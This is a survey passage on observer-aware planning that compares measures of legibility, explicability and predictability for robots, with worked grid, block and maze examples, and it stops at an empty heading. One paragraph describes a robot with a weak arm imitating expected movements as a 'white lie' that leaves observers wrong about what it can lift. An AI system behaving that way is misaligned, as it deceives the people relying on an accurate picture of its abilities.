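Other planning models also have rewards that depend on a belief. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, introduced the ρ-POMDP, in which the reward ρ(b, a) depends on the agent's own belief about the world. It suits tasks such as surveillance, where the agent's job is to gather information. For example, an agent that has looked for a hidden object everywhere except one place knows where the object is without having seen it, but a reward based only on the current state and action can't reflect that knowledge.

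Araya-López and colleagues proved that if the reward ρ is convex, the value function is convex too. Measures of certainty are usually convex, since they are highest when the agent is sure of one state and lowest when all states are equally likely. Existing POMDP algorithms then need only small changes, because linear pieces can closely approximate a convex reward.

Some useful rewards are not convex. For example, a museum's monitoring system might earn a reward for each visitor it locates with enough certainty, so the reward rises sharply around a threshold. In 2018, Fehr, Buffet and colleagues showed in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions* that if the reward changes with the belief at a bounded rate, so does the optimal value over any finite horizon. The values of a ρ-POMDP with such a reward therefore have no jumps, whereas the observer's use of Bayes' rule can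 create one in an OAMDP even when the reward is smooth.

An agent in a ρ-POMDP can choose how much to learn but not what it will learn. It expects its new belief to equal its current one on average, so it can't plan to become more confident of a particular answer. An agent in an OAMDP can plan to make the observer more confident of a particular answer. For example, taking Detour raises the observer's belief in A whatever the robot wants.

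Miura and Zilberstein also classify the OAMDP as a special case of a much broader model, the decision process with non-Markovian rewards (NMRDP), in which the reward can depend on the whole sequence of states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The reward for giving the pill now depends on when the patient last took one.

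The usual remedy is to add just enough history to the state. In Thiébaux and colleagues' simplest case, the process has two states, and a condition p is true in one of them. The agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. Adding one bit that records whether p has been true before gives four states, and the reward then depends only on the current state. Every run of the old process corresponds to a run of the new one with the same probabilities and rewards, so an optimal policy for the new process is also optimal for the old one.

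The observer's belief can be added to the state of an OAMDP in the same way. Researchers on NMRDPs usually describe the rewarded behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "p has been true at some point", and a finite number of yes-or-no facts is enough to keep track of such a statement. A belief, however, is a list of probabilities, and as the trips west and back show, there may be no limit to how many different beliefs can occur in one cell.

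### Starting from a model with two agents

Miura and Zilberstein also derived the OAMDP from the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), a general model of interacting agents. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) extended the POMDP so that an agent holds beliefs about the physical state and about models of other agents. Those models may contain beliefs about the first agent, which may contain further beliefs, and so on. If the nesting has no limit, a computer can only approach the optimal solution.

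In an I-POMDP for the watched agent, an *interactive state* consists of the physical state s and a model of the observer. In Miura and Zilberstein's 2021 version, this model has three parts: what the observer is able to see, what it has seen and done so far (z), and how it chooses its actions (f). The agent normally knows none of this for certain. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates its belief by

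b′(is′) ∝ Σ b(is) · Σ f(z, c) · P(o | s′, a, c) · P(is′ | is, a, c),

where the outer sum is over the possible present interactive states "is" and the inner one over the observer's possible actions c. The agent has to consider every situation it might be in, everything the observer might do, and everything the observer might have seen.

Five assumptions reduce this to an OAMDP:

1. The observer is passive. Its only available action is to do nothing.
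2. The agent knows how the observer sees and interprets things.
3. The observer sees every state and every action of the agent.
4. The agent sees every state.
5. The agent's reward can be expressed through B and R.

The proof shows that, under these assumptions, the agent is always certain of the interactive state. At the start, the agent knows the physical state and the observer's model, and the observer hasn't seen anything happen yet, so only one interactive state is possible.

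Now suppose that the agent is certain of the interactive state at some later time t. The outer sum then has only one term. The inner sum does too, because a passive observer can only do nothing. The physical state may change at random, but the agent sees the new state s′, so it can rule out all the others. The observer also sees s′ and a, so the agent knows that the observer's record is now the old record plus a and s′. The observer's way of seeing and interpreting things stays the same. Only one new interactive state is left, so the agent is also certain at time t + 1.

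On a slippery floor, for example, a robot about to step north doesn't know whether it will reach the next cell or stay where it is. After the step, it knows which happened and that the observer saw it too.

The agent never needs a belief about the observer, so the planner can drop it. The chance of moving from one interactive state to the next is T(s, a, s′), and B turns the observer's record into the belief that R takes as input. In 2024, Miura and Zilberstein gave a similar proof for agents that can also send messages. Their interactive state stores the observer's belief itself.

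The value function of an OAMDP can curve or jump as the observer's belief changes, even though OAMDPs are a special case of I-POMDPs, whose value functions Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi showed to be piecewise linear and convex. The two results are consistent because they concern different beliefs. An I-POMDP's value function is convex in the agent's belief about interactive states. In an OAMDP, the agent is always certain of the interactive state, and the observer's belief is part of that state, like the robot's position. Convexity in the agent's belief does not limit how the value varies from one state to another.

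The simpler model also needs less information, because a designer doesn't have to specify how the two agents' actions combine to change the world or what each agent can see. Finding an optimal policy is still hard in the worst case, but less so than for an I-POMDP.

### What the assumptions leave out

With a passive observer, the agent can't account for how the observer might respond. For example, it can't slow down to invite someone to go first or notice that a signal has gone unused. Miura and Zilberstein mention a multi-agent model by Lo and colleagues (2020) in which the agent may choose not to be legible if being legible wouldn't help anyone. By contrast, an OAMDP agent with a reward for legibility keeps making sacrifices to be clear even if nobody will act on what it conveys.

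The assumption that the agent knows the observer's model rules out learning about the observer. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether β is 1 or 3 for the person watching. The planner could still keep one belief for each possible observer and average the rewards, though this makes the state larger. But the robot can learn which observer it has only if the observer reacts in some way, and a passive observer gives no sign of what they have concluded.

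The proof still works for an observer who doesn't see everything, such as someone whose view is blocked or who looks away, as long as the agent knows what the observer has seen. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze experiments, the observer could see the robot's positions but not its attempted moves, which strictly speaking breaks the assumption that the observer sees everything. The reduction still works because the robot knows its own positions and can reconstruct what the observer saw. Lepers and colleagues build on the same idea by letting the observer see only part of what happens but giving the agent access to the observer's observations.

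The model assumes that the agent sees every state, which is false for a robot with unreliable sensors. If the robot isn't sure which cell it is in, it can't be sure what the observer has just seen either, so it needs beliefs about both. The planning problem is then at least as general as a POMDP.

The assumption about the reward excludes goals that depend on anything about the observer other than its belief about the agent's type. For example, a robot tutor might care whether a student can solve the next exercise. A planner could use the student's belief about the robot's intention as a stand-in for this ability, but a student may understand the intention and still be unable to solve the exercise.

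### Is the pedestrian really passive?

In the crosswalk example, the pedestrian is both the observer and part of the physical state, with a position from 0 to 10. Their beliefs about the car do not affect how they walk.

Miura and Zilberstein's defence is that the car is the one that has to adapt. This is a good reason to require the car to stop regardless of what the pedestrian thinks, but a less convincing reason to ignore how the pedestrian reacts.

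In the model, a collision is possible while the pedestrian is between positions 4 and 8. A pedestrian who starts at position 0 gets past this stretch after ten steps on average, whether the car brakes early or late. A real pedestrian might wait at the kerb until the car has clearly slowed down. A stationary car would lose 5 points for each step the pedestrian waits, so braking early could save the car time as well as reassure the pedestrian. The planner does not account for this benefit and may brake too late. It also does not account for the opposite risk, that a reassured pedestrian steps out before the car can stop.

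The defence therefore works best if the aim is for the pedestrian to feel safe, because that depends on what they believe. It works less well if the aim is to get them across quickly, because that depends on how they act on that belief.

It is weaker still for an example that Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2024, in which a driverless car has to move into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle while another car approaches. Slowing down or keeping to the right suggests it will yield, and speeding up or moving towards the centre suggests it won't. Both cars have to adapt to each other, and the main reason to signal is to influence whether the other driver goes or waits, but the model assumes the other driver is passive.

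Some reactions would be fairly easy to add. A designer could let the pedestrian step forward with probability 0.9 if they think the car is probably aware of them and with probability 0.3 if they don't. The transitions would then depend on the belief, which the definition of an OAMDP doesn't allow. But the car would still know the belief, and the current state and belief would determine the probability of each next state and belief, so the planner could still treat the problem as an MDP over state-belief pairs. This would not be enough for a pedestrian who plans ahead, for instance by putting one foot on the road to see whether the car slows down, because the car would then need a model of what the pedestrian is trying to find out.

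## Legibility, explicability and showing ability

Once the types and the belief function are defined, a designer can change an agent's behaviour by changing the reward. Miura and Zilberstein demonstrate this in a maze with two possible goals, A and B, where the agent's goal is A. When rewarded for legibility, the agent first detours south to show that it isn't heading for B. When rewarded for explicability, it moves steadily towards A. When rewarded for both, it takes a smaller detour.

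### Four scores for legibility

Every measure of legibility is based on how strongly the observer's evidence points to the true goal θ*. They differ in when that evidence counts and how much weight it gets.

Dragan and Srinivasa average the belief in the true goal over the whole movement and give the early parts more weight:

legibility = Σ f(t) · bₜ(θ*) / Σ f(t), with f(t) = T − t.

Here T is the total duration and bₜ is the belief at time t. (The robot in the paper moves continuously, so the paper uses integrals instead of sums.) A longer path gives less weight to the uncertain start, so scores can be compared fairly only between paths of the same duration.

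In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) treat the observer's belief as a planning objective. Their planner looks for a quick way to make the agent's true goal the best explanation of its actions. Miura and Zilberstein describe the resulting measure as the cost the agent accumulates before the observer's belief in the true goal reaches a threshold.

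The agent may even set its task aside until the observer is convinced of its goal. In one example, a robot has to spell BASH with blocks, and the observer thinks the word could also be HABS. The efficient way to start either word is to pick up H and put it on the table, which gives the observer no clue. The robot picks up S instead and builds ASH on top of the B. If it assumes the observer still isn't convinced, it may take A off and put it back on. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an adult who keeps bumping into a closed cupboard to show a toddler that they want to put something inside.

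In their OAMDP experiments, Miura and Zilberstein score the observer's belief by minus its Euclidean distance from certainty in the true type. With two types, this distance is √2 · (1 − b(θ*)), so it depends only on b(θ*), the probability the observer assigns to the true type. With more types, the score also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed, and it is lower when that probability is concentrated on one other type than when it is spread over several.

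They also suggest the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this target is the logarithm of b(θ*). Raising b(θ*) from 0.05 to 0.10 then adds as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 1. With the Euclidean distance and two types, the first increase adds only a tenth as much as the second. The logarithm therefore suits a designer who mainly wants to keep the observer from being badly wrong.

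The fourth measure ignores the observer's accumulated belief. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, introduced the policy-legible MDP, in which each action earns a reward for how well it would identify the goal on its own:

r_leg(s, a) = P(θ* | s, a) ∝ P(s, a | θ*) · P(θ*).

Since this reward depends only on the current state and action, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Faria and colleagues found that the method produced legible behaviour significantly faster than an earlier model that tracks the observer's belief, at a similar level of legibility. They also found that a program inferring a task's purpose from examples learned faster from the method's legible examples than from optimal ones.

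The table gives the four scores for the three shortest routes to A on the nine-cell grid, with a threshold of 0.8 and no discounting. In the top row, the observer expects a step west with probability 0.9 if the robot's goal is A and 0.1 if it is B.

| Route | Weighted average | Cost to reach 0.8 | Minus total distance | Total one-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, north, north | 0.67 | 1 | −1.12 | 2.10 |
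| North, west, north | 0.55 | 2 | −1.67 | 1.96 |
| North, north, west | 0.50 | 3 | −2.12 | 1.90 |

All four scores put the routes in the same order, but small changes can make the scores disagree. If the threshold is 0.85 instead of 0.8, the first route reaches it in two steps and the other two reach it only on arrival, so those two tie. A threshold also gives the agent no credit for making the observer more certain beyond that point.

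The one-step reward has a different weakness because it doesn't depend on what the observer already believes. A robot that should take Detour when the observer's belief in A is 0.5 may do better with Direct when that belief is 0.9, but a policy-legible robot would choose the same route in both cases. It may therefore keep signalling to an observer who has already understood, or make no extra effort after a misleading start.

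*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) shortens the reward to P(s, a | θ*) when all goals are equally likely beforehand. Read literally, this formula would give a first step west and a first step north on the grid the same reward, because both have probability 0.45 if the robot's goal is A. But only the step west is unlikely if the goal is B, so it is the clearer signal of A. To capture this difference, the planner has to divide each probability by the action's total probability under all the goals.

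### Legible leaders in teams

The 2025 paper tested whether a legible agent helps a team finish its work. One agent, the leader, knew the order in which the team had to deal with several targets. The other, the follower, was a program that used Bayesian inference to work out the next target from the leader's actions, and then acted on its conclusions. Some leaders followed an optimal policy for the task, while others followed a policy-legible one.

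In the first experiment, two agents collected six pieces of food from a grid, and both had to be present to pick up each piece. Faria and colleagues ran about 250 simulations with a legible leader and about 250 with an optimal one on each of seven grid sizes. On the 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids, the teams were about equally fast, averaging 38 and 54 steps with a legible leader and 39 and 55 with an optimal one. On the other five sizes, teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps. Their followers also identified the next piece sooner, by up to one step per piece on grids up to 8 × 8 and by about 8 to 17 steps per piece on larger ones. Larger grids gave the leader more ways to keep clear of the other pieces of food.

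In the second experiment, two hunters chased seven prey that always moved as far away from the hunters as they could. On a 10 × 10 grid, teams with a legible leader caught all the prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for teams with an optimal leader. The advantage disappeared on larger grids, where both kinds of team needed about 135 steps (15 × 15) and about 315 steps (20 × 20). Followers of the legible leader still identified the next prey sooner on the 15 × 15 grid.

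Faria and colleagues suggest that an optimal leader pursued the prey more directly, which gave them less opportunity to cluster and made up for the leader being harder to read. They propose that a leader could act legibly while the prey are spread out and switch to the optimal policy when clusters start to form.

These results show that the benefits of legibility can offset its drawbacks when a teammate uses the information. They are weaker evidence about human teammates, because the follower interpreted actions in much the same way as the model used in the leader's reward.

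### What a clearer route is worth

The legible leaders optimised only the legibility reward. A reward based purely on the observer's belief can leave the agent with little reason to finish its task. Lepers and colleagues had this problem in a grid where crossing one row on the left makes the observer almost sure that the agent wants the left goal. The penalties for being unclear then become so small that their algorithm had trouble finding a policy that reliably reaches the goal. They solved this by adding a task reward. A positive reward for every step on which the observer believes the right thing can be even worse, because it rewards the agent for not finishing.

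Most designers will therefore want to combine the two. Suppose the robot that wants A has to choose between Direct and Detour, and its reward is

λ · task + (1 − λ) · (belief in A).

Detour costs 1 point on the task. With β = 1, it leaves the observer's belief in A about 0.24 higher than Direct does. If this difference counts for k steps and both routes take equally many steps, Detour is worthwhile when

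(1 − λ) · 0.24 · k > λ, or λ < 0.24k / (1 + 0.24k).

The robot takes Detour only if λ is below about 0.19 when the observer would otherwise stay unsure for one more step, or below about 0.49 when the observer would stay unsure for four. A robot with λ = 0.3 would therefore take Direct in the first case and Detour in the second. This is why signals tend to come early in a legible plan, even without the explicit time weights that Dragan and Srinivasa use.

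Discounting makes the signal slightly less valuable. With γ = 0.9, the four steps after the choice count as about 3.1 steps, and the limit falls from 0.49 to 0.43.

The limits also depend on the observer's β. With β = 3, Detour raises the belief by 0.46 compared with Direct, and the limits become 0.32 for one step and 0.65 for four. If a designer chooses λ = 0.25 and assumes β = 3, the robot takes Detour for a single step of benefit. If the observer's β is really 1, that benefit is too small to justify Detour at the chosen λ.

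Like β, λ can only be interpreted relative to the units of the task reward. At λ = 0.5, one step of complete certainty in A, compared with none, is worth one task point. At λ = 0.2, it is worth four. If the designer changes the task point from a minute of travel to a second, the designer has to lower λ from 0.5 to about 0.016 to keep the same balance.

Dragan and Srinivasa limit a motion's cost instead of choosing a weight. When the limit is active, each improvement to the path follows the same direction as it would for the score "legibility minus λ times cost", where the planner calculates λ. Setting a limit may be easier for a designer who knows how much delay is acceptable but not how much weight to give a change in the observer's belief. However, the planner may go all the way to the limit for a tiny gain in legibility.

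*Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) adds a weighted penalty while an agent learns by trial and error. The types are whole policies instead of destinations, so the method also works for agents that never finish, such as a robot patrolling a building. It made agents more legible without loss to them, as long as the weight was reasonable. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty on a floor with coloured cells, where each policy is associated with one colour. The penalty discourages actions that are likely under the other policies, so the agent is expected to keep off the other colours.

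### Explicability and the random agent

The detour calculation leaves out the chance that an odd route makes the observer think something is wrong with the robot. Explicability measures how well the agent avoids this reaction.

The early measures didn't use beliefs about types. Zhang and colleagues relied on people's labels for what each action was for, but Chakraborti and colleagues object that someone may be able to label every action in a plan that they would never have expected. Other researchers measured the distance between plans directly, and Miura and Zilberstein describe the early work in general in these terms. In Sreedharan and colleagues' version, the score of a plan π is

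E(π) = −min D(π, π′), over all the plans π′ that the observer expects.

The distance D could be the difference in cost or the number of actions that differ. If the observer knows that the robot wants A and expects it to take Direct, Detour has a cost distance of 1 and a score of −1.

This doesn't fit easily into an OAMDP, where the reward depends on beliefs about types, not a list of expected plans. When actions have uncertain effects, the same policy can also produce many paths.

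In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) solve this by adding a type, θ0, to the observer's list, which stands for "none of the explanations I had in mind". They model θ0 as a random agent that is equally likely to do anything it can do. A behaviour is explicable if the observer gives θ0 a low probability after seeing it. An OAMDP designer can therefore add θ0 to the types and use −b(θ0) as the reward.

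When the observer has only one other explanation, this version ranks complete plans in the same order as the cost distance does. The random agent gives every plan the same probability, so the more a plan costs under the ordinary explanation, the more likely it makes θ0. Suppose the observer knows that a working robot would want A, but thinks there is a 0.1 chance that this one is random. With β = 1, the probability of θ0 falls to 0.07 after Direct and rises to 0.17 after Detour.

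The Bayesian version also depends on what else the agent could have done. If there were a second route as good as Direct, the probability of θ0 after Detour would be 0.19 instead of 0.17, even though Detour's distance from the best plan would be the same. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that this is reasonable, because the robot would have passed up more good options.

An explicable action doesn't have to reveal the goal. Suppose the observer of the nine-cell grid gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and θ0 a probability of 0.1, and a random robot takes each of the three steps equally often. A first step north is efficient for both goals, so the probability of θ0 falls to 0.08. A first step west reveals more about the goal, but the probability of θ0 rises to 0.12 because the step would be odd for a robot with goal B. Explicability and revealing the goal can therefore conflict slightly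 even when the robot wastes no effort.

The conflict is larger for detours. A follow-up paper, *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021), describes an office robot that can move only down, left or right. The observer thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail. A planner that ignores θ0 may send the robot on an extremely roundabout route to the coffee because that route makes it impossible to reach the mail. However bad the route is for getting coffee, it only has to be worse for getting mail. With θ0 on the list, the observer can conclude that the robot is doing neither.

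The same thing happens with the observer with β = 3 who initially gives a random robot a probability of 0.1. This observer's belief in A is 0.29 after Detour and 0.46 after Direct, so Direct now reveals the goal better. A starting probability of about 0.05 for θ0 is enough to cancel Detour's advantage.

Sreedharan and colleagues sum this up as "Inexplicable plans are also illegible". In their user study, most people who saw a roundabout route thought the robot had neither goal. But a mildly odd action can still make the robot's goal clearer. If β is 1 instead of 3, the belief in A is 0.54 after Detour and 0.42 after Direct. This is true even though the robot looks stranger after Detour, when the belief in θ0 is 0.22, than after Direct, when it is 0.06.

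The designer has to decide how much the strangeness matters. If the belief part of the reward is b(A) − w · b(θ0), Detour gains 0.114 over Direct from the first term and loses 0.158 · w from the second. If w is above about 0.72, the robot should take Direct even if time and effort don't matter.

In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, a smaller detour balances the two aims, because moving away from the goals also makes the agent look more random. For explicability alone, their search found no policy better than the ordinary optimal one. This makes sense when the observer and the agent have the same model of the task, because the observer then expects efficient behaviour.

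### Showing ability

An agent can make its abilities legible as well as its goals. Miura and Zilberstein give two examples with blocks. In one, the agent shows what it wants to spell, and in the other it shows what it can lift. Picking up a block always works, but when the agent tries to put a block down, it drops it on the table one time in ten. The agent loses 1 point for every action.

In the first example, the agent wants to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks it might want RAMS. An efficient agent would start by taking S off the stack, but this is a good first move for either word. The most legible policy starts by putting R on top of A, which makes RAMS harder to spell than ARMS.

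In the second, the R block has an unusual shape, and the observer doesn't know whether the agent can handle it. The agent is one of two types, *capable* or *incapable*. A capable agent loses 1 point for picking up R, and an incapable one loses 3. An agent rewarded for the observer's belief that it is capable first picks up R and puts it down again, just to show that it can.

This works because an incapable agent would lose more by attempting the demonstration. Suppose the observer compares getting on with the task to lifting R needlessly and putting it back, and assumes that a capable agent would lose 2 points by demonstrating and an incapable one 4. With β = 1, the observer expects a capable agent to demonstrate with probability 0.12 and an incapable one with probability 0.02. One demonstration raises the observer's belief in *capable* from 0.5 to 0.87, a second raises it to 0.98 and a third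 to 0.997.

Lifting the block is therefore strong evidence of capability but not proof, because the incapable agent in this model can also lift it, at a higher cost.

An agent that cares only about showing its ability may keep lifting R and never spell anything, because every repetition still adds a little evidence. Miura and Zilberstein point out that a reward for explicability can prevent this. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.1 for θ0 and 0.45 for each of the other types, and a random agent lifts R half the time. After one demonstration, belief in *capable* rises from 0.45 to 0.48, but belief in θ0 jumps to 0.45. After a second, belief in *capable* drops to 0.20 and belief in θ0 reaches 0.79, so what may have looked like a test after one lift now looks like a fault.

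An agent can use the same two types to show that it can't do something if it is rewarded for the observer's belief in *incapable*. This could be useful if the observer would then help, although a passive observer in an OAMDP never does.

### Why the aims conflict and who sets the weights

An action is good evidence that an agent has goal A if an agent with a different goal would be much less likely to take it. An action is explicable if some agent the observer has in mind would be likely to take it. It is efficient if it gets the task done with little time or effort. A single action can meet all three conditions, but the actions that best rule out another goal, B, are often poor ways of reaching A.

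According to Sreedharan and colleagues, earlier researchers avoided part of this conflict through their assumptions. Those studying legibility set the probability of θ0 to zero, so no behaviour could make the observer doubt the list of goals. Those studying explicability gave the observer only one explanation of the agent, so there was no ambiguity. The conflict appears once the observer can both be unsure of the goal and suspect that none of the explanations is right.

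Explicability can also conflict with giving the observer an accurate picture of the agent. If the observer doesn't consider the agent's true type possible, the agent can look sensible by acting like a type the observer does consider. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. For example, a robot with a weak arm might copy the movements people expect of a healthy one, which would avoid surprising them but leave them with a false idea of what it can lift. A milder option is for the robot to pick, from the plans that are optimal for its own task, the one closest to what people expect, though this still doesn't correct their mistake.

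Solving an OAMDP gives the best policy for any given set of weights, but the designer has to choose the weights. That choice depends on facts outside the model, such as how long the observer will stay uncertain, what they will do with the information and how much harm a misunderstanding would do.

When the agent and the observer share a task, the designer can try several weights and keep the ones that make the team perform best. The two experiments by Faria and colleagues suggest that the best weights would differ between collecting food and chasing prey, and perhaps between small and large grids. The driverless car and the pedestrian have no shared score. Braking early delays the passengers but reassures the pedestrian, so whoever sets the weights has to decide how many seconds of delay that reassurance justifies.

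## Predictability

Even when a robot's behaviour is perfectly legible, an observer may not be able to predict its next action. Someone clearing a table with a robot knows what the robot is trying to do, but to stay out of its way, they also need to know which cup it will pick up next.

Dragan and colleagues distinguished legibility from predictability by whether an observer infers the goal from the action or the action from the goal. Pouring coffee beans into a grinder is legible if someone watching can infer that you want coffee. It is predictable if someone who already knows you want coffee would expect you to do it.

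### Scoring a path by its cost

Dragan and Srinivasa score the predictability of a path ξ by

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ)),

where C is whatever cost the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. The cheapest path has the highest score, and every extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

For a robot heading for A, Detour is less predictable than Direct because it costs one unit more. However, Detour is more legible under Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for inferring goals.

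The same conflict appeared in scores calculated for HERB, a two-armed robot reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility. A reach that swung out to the side, away from the other object, scored lower for predictability (0.42) and higher for legibility (0.67).

The two scores conflict only in some scenes. If three objects stand in a row and the robot's goal is the middle one, the direct path is both the most predictable and the most legible, because a bend to either side would suggest that the goal is one of the outer objects.

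Miura and Zilberstein point out that an agent in an OAMDP can maximise this kind of predictability by maximising the ordinary task reward. An agent that shares the observer's idea of cost can therefore be predictable by being efficient, without considering the observer.

But efficient behaviour isn't always easy to guess. On the nine-cell grid, for example, three routes to A are equally short. Sreedharan and colleagues instead make the score inversely proportional to the number of ways the observer thinks the robot could finish. If only shortest routes count, a first step west scores twice as high as a first step north.

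### Beginnings that give away the ending

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, replaced the count with a probability. They call a plan *t-predictable* if an observer who knows the task can work out the rest of the plan from its first t actions. If the observer expects cheaper plans to be more likely, in the same way as in the standard belief function, the t-predictability of a plan is

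exp(−β · c(rest of the plan)) / Σ exp(−β · c(r)),

where c is the cost and the sum is over every way r of finishing the task after the first t actions. With t = 0, the observer has to guess the whole plan before it starts, and the best plan is again the cheapest one.

In one example, a robot has to visit five targets in any order. The shortest tour starts with target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, the tour is longer, but after that first move an observer can be fairly sure that the robot will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

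A legible robot has a fixed message to convey, its goal, and looks for actions that reveal it. A t-predictable robot instead chooses both the beginning and the ending of its plan, and may pick a different ending because it is easier to signal. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a household robot picks up a knife. Legibility would help you see that it is going to slice vegetables, and t-predictability would help you see the order in which it will slice them.

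The cost of the actions already taken cancels out of the formula, so the robot can make a very wasteful first move if it leaves only one sensible way to continue. Suppose opening move X leaves two equally good ways to finish, each costing 4, while opening move Y leaves one that costs 4 and another that costs 7. With β = 1, the best plan that starts with X has a 1-predictability of 0.50, and the best plan that starts with Y has 0.95, even if Y itself costs a hundred times as much as X. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) also note that this kind of predictability allows unlikely opening moves. When the robot only chooses the order of a few nearby targets, the waste can't be very large, but in other tasks a designer would need to include the cost of the whole plan.

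The designer also has to know how much the observer will see before the observer has to make a prediction. In a sample layout, Fisac and colleagues compared plans made for observers who had seen zero, one or two targets visited. Each plan was the easiest of the three to predict for the observer it was made for. The plan for two observed targets began with a move that looked irrational on its own.

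### Why whole plans make poor types

An OAMDP can represent t-predictability in principle. The observer knows the goal and is unsure only about the plan, so each possible plan has to be a separate type. Miura and Zilberstein note that this takes an exponential number of types. A robot with five targets can visit them in 120 orders, and one with ten targets in about 3.6 million.

Fisac and colleagues sped up the calculation by including only the most efficient ways of finishing in the sum, since less efficient ones add very little to it. In tests on 270 random layouts, this shortcut chose the same plan as the exact method in 242 for t = 1 and in 263 for t = 2. Where they differed, the shortcut's plan was on average 99% as predictable as the best one, and never less than 89.5%.

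The shortcut doesn't make whole plans any more suitable as types, though. In an OAMDP, the agent's true type is fixed from the start and the designer writes the reward around it, whereas here the planner would still be deciding which plan to make true. Chance events can also prevent the agent from following a path that the observer had correctly predicted, for example when a robot on a slippery floor tries to go north but stays where it is.

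### Betting on the next step

*How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Lemonnier and colleagues, 2024) avoids these problems by having the observer predict one step at a time. In its model, the *predictable OAMDP* (pOAMDP), the observer knows the task, sees the current state and predicts either the agent's next action or the next state. The agent receives a penalty for each wrong prediction. The observer now has a new action or state to infer at every step.

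To place a bet on the next action, the observer solves the MDP for the task and picks the action that the agent is most likely to take. To bet on the next state, the observer also has to consider what each action might lead to:

P̂(s′ | s) = Σ π̂(a | s) · T(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a.

The observer picks the state with the highest probability. If several options are equally likely, the observer chooses one of them at random. The agent's reward for the step is

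R = (probability that the bet is right) − 1.

A bet that is certain to be right gives a reward of 0, and one that is certain to be wrong gives −1. If the observer guesses between two equally likely actions and the agent takes one of them, the reward is −0.5. Without discounting, the rewards add up to minus the expected number of wrong bets. For example, if the optimal value at the start is −1.5, the observer will make 1.5 wrong bets on average even under the most predictable policy.

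On the nine-cell grid, an observer who knows that the robot wants A bets on its next action. West and north are equally good first steps, so the first bet carries a penalty of 0.5 whichever one the robot takes. After a step west, north is the only efficient action until the robot arrives, so the total penalty is 0.5. After a step north, the robot is in the centre, where west and north are again equally good, so the second bet adds another 0.5, for a total of 1. The most predictable route is therefore west-north-north, which is also the most legible one.

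Because the observer sees the state, each bet depends only on the agent's current state. The problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with a new reward, which takes much less computation to solve than a general OAMDP.

The observer's bets on actions also don't depend on β, as long as it is above zero, because β changes how likely the best action is but not which action is best. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess its value. However, the observer always bets on the best action, however small its advantage. If one corridor is 50 steps long and another is 51, the observer always bets on the shorter one, while a real person might not notice any difference.

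### Why the agent prefers corridors

An open room usually has many shortest paths across it. If the exit is four steps east and four steps north, there are 70. As long as the robot still has to go both east and north, the observer can only guess its next step, and will be wrong half the time on average. If the robot zigzags, the observer has to guess for seven steps and makes 3.5 errors on average. If it goes straight to a wall and then follows it, the observer has to guess for only four steps and makes 2 errors on average.

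Suppose a corridor also leads to the exit but is two steps longer than the way through the room. The observer bets that the robot will enter the room, so entering the corridor causes one error. After one step in the corridor, the routes onward and back are equally long, which adds another 0.5. From then on, every bet is right. The corridor therefore causes 1.5 errors and the room at least 2, so the robot takes the corridor.

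The reward here counts only errors, so the robot has no direct reason to avoid extra steps. But a long detour is unpredictable, because the observer keeps expecting the robot to turn back. If the corridor were four steps longer than the room, taking it would cause 2.5 errors, and the robot would cross the room instead.

Lepers, Lemonnier and colleagues found this preference in mazes of rooms and corridors. The table compares the most predictable policy with an efficient one that chooses at random between equally short routes. The errors are the model's predictions for bets on actions, but the paper also reports a test with people.

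| Maze | Efficient policy: steps | Efficient policy: errors | Predictable policy: steps | Predictable policy: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 2.9 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Second | 13 | 3.3 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Sixth | 84 | 10.5 | 86 | 2.7 |
| Seventh | 29 | 2.6 | 29 | 1.7 |

In the sixth maze, the largest of the seven, two extra steps avoided about three quarters of the errors. In five of the seven mazes, the predictable policy took no more steps than the efficient one and differed only in its choice among equally short routes.

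Discounting can affect which of these routes the agent takes. In the third maze, the agent could go through a corridor and then a room, or through a room and then a corridor. It had no preference without discounting, but took the corridor first when discounting was added, because later errors then counted for less.

The researchers also tried a firefighting task, in which the agent goes back and forth between fires and water sources. The predictable agent sometimes passed up the nearest fire or water source for a farther one that was easier to predict.

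Making actions predictable and making states predictable usually led to the same behaviour in these mazes, because the agent's actions had deterministic effects. Another maze offered two corridors that took equally long on average, one of which had slippery cells. An agent optimizing for predictable actions had no preference between the corridors, since the right action was obvious in both. When the agent optimized for a predictable next state instead, it avoided the slippery corridor, even though this meant first making a move the observer didn't expect.

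*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics Through Entropy Rate Minimization* measures predictability by the entropy rate of the agent's path, which is the average amount of new randomness per step, instead of modelling a betting observer. It trains the agent to keep this rate low while earning a high task reward. An agent that always takes the same strange route on a dry floor has an entropy rate of zero, so this measure, like mutual information, suits an observer who already knows the agent's habits, while the betting model is better for a newcomer.

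### An agent that never finishes

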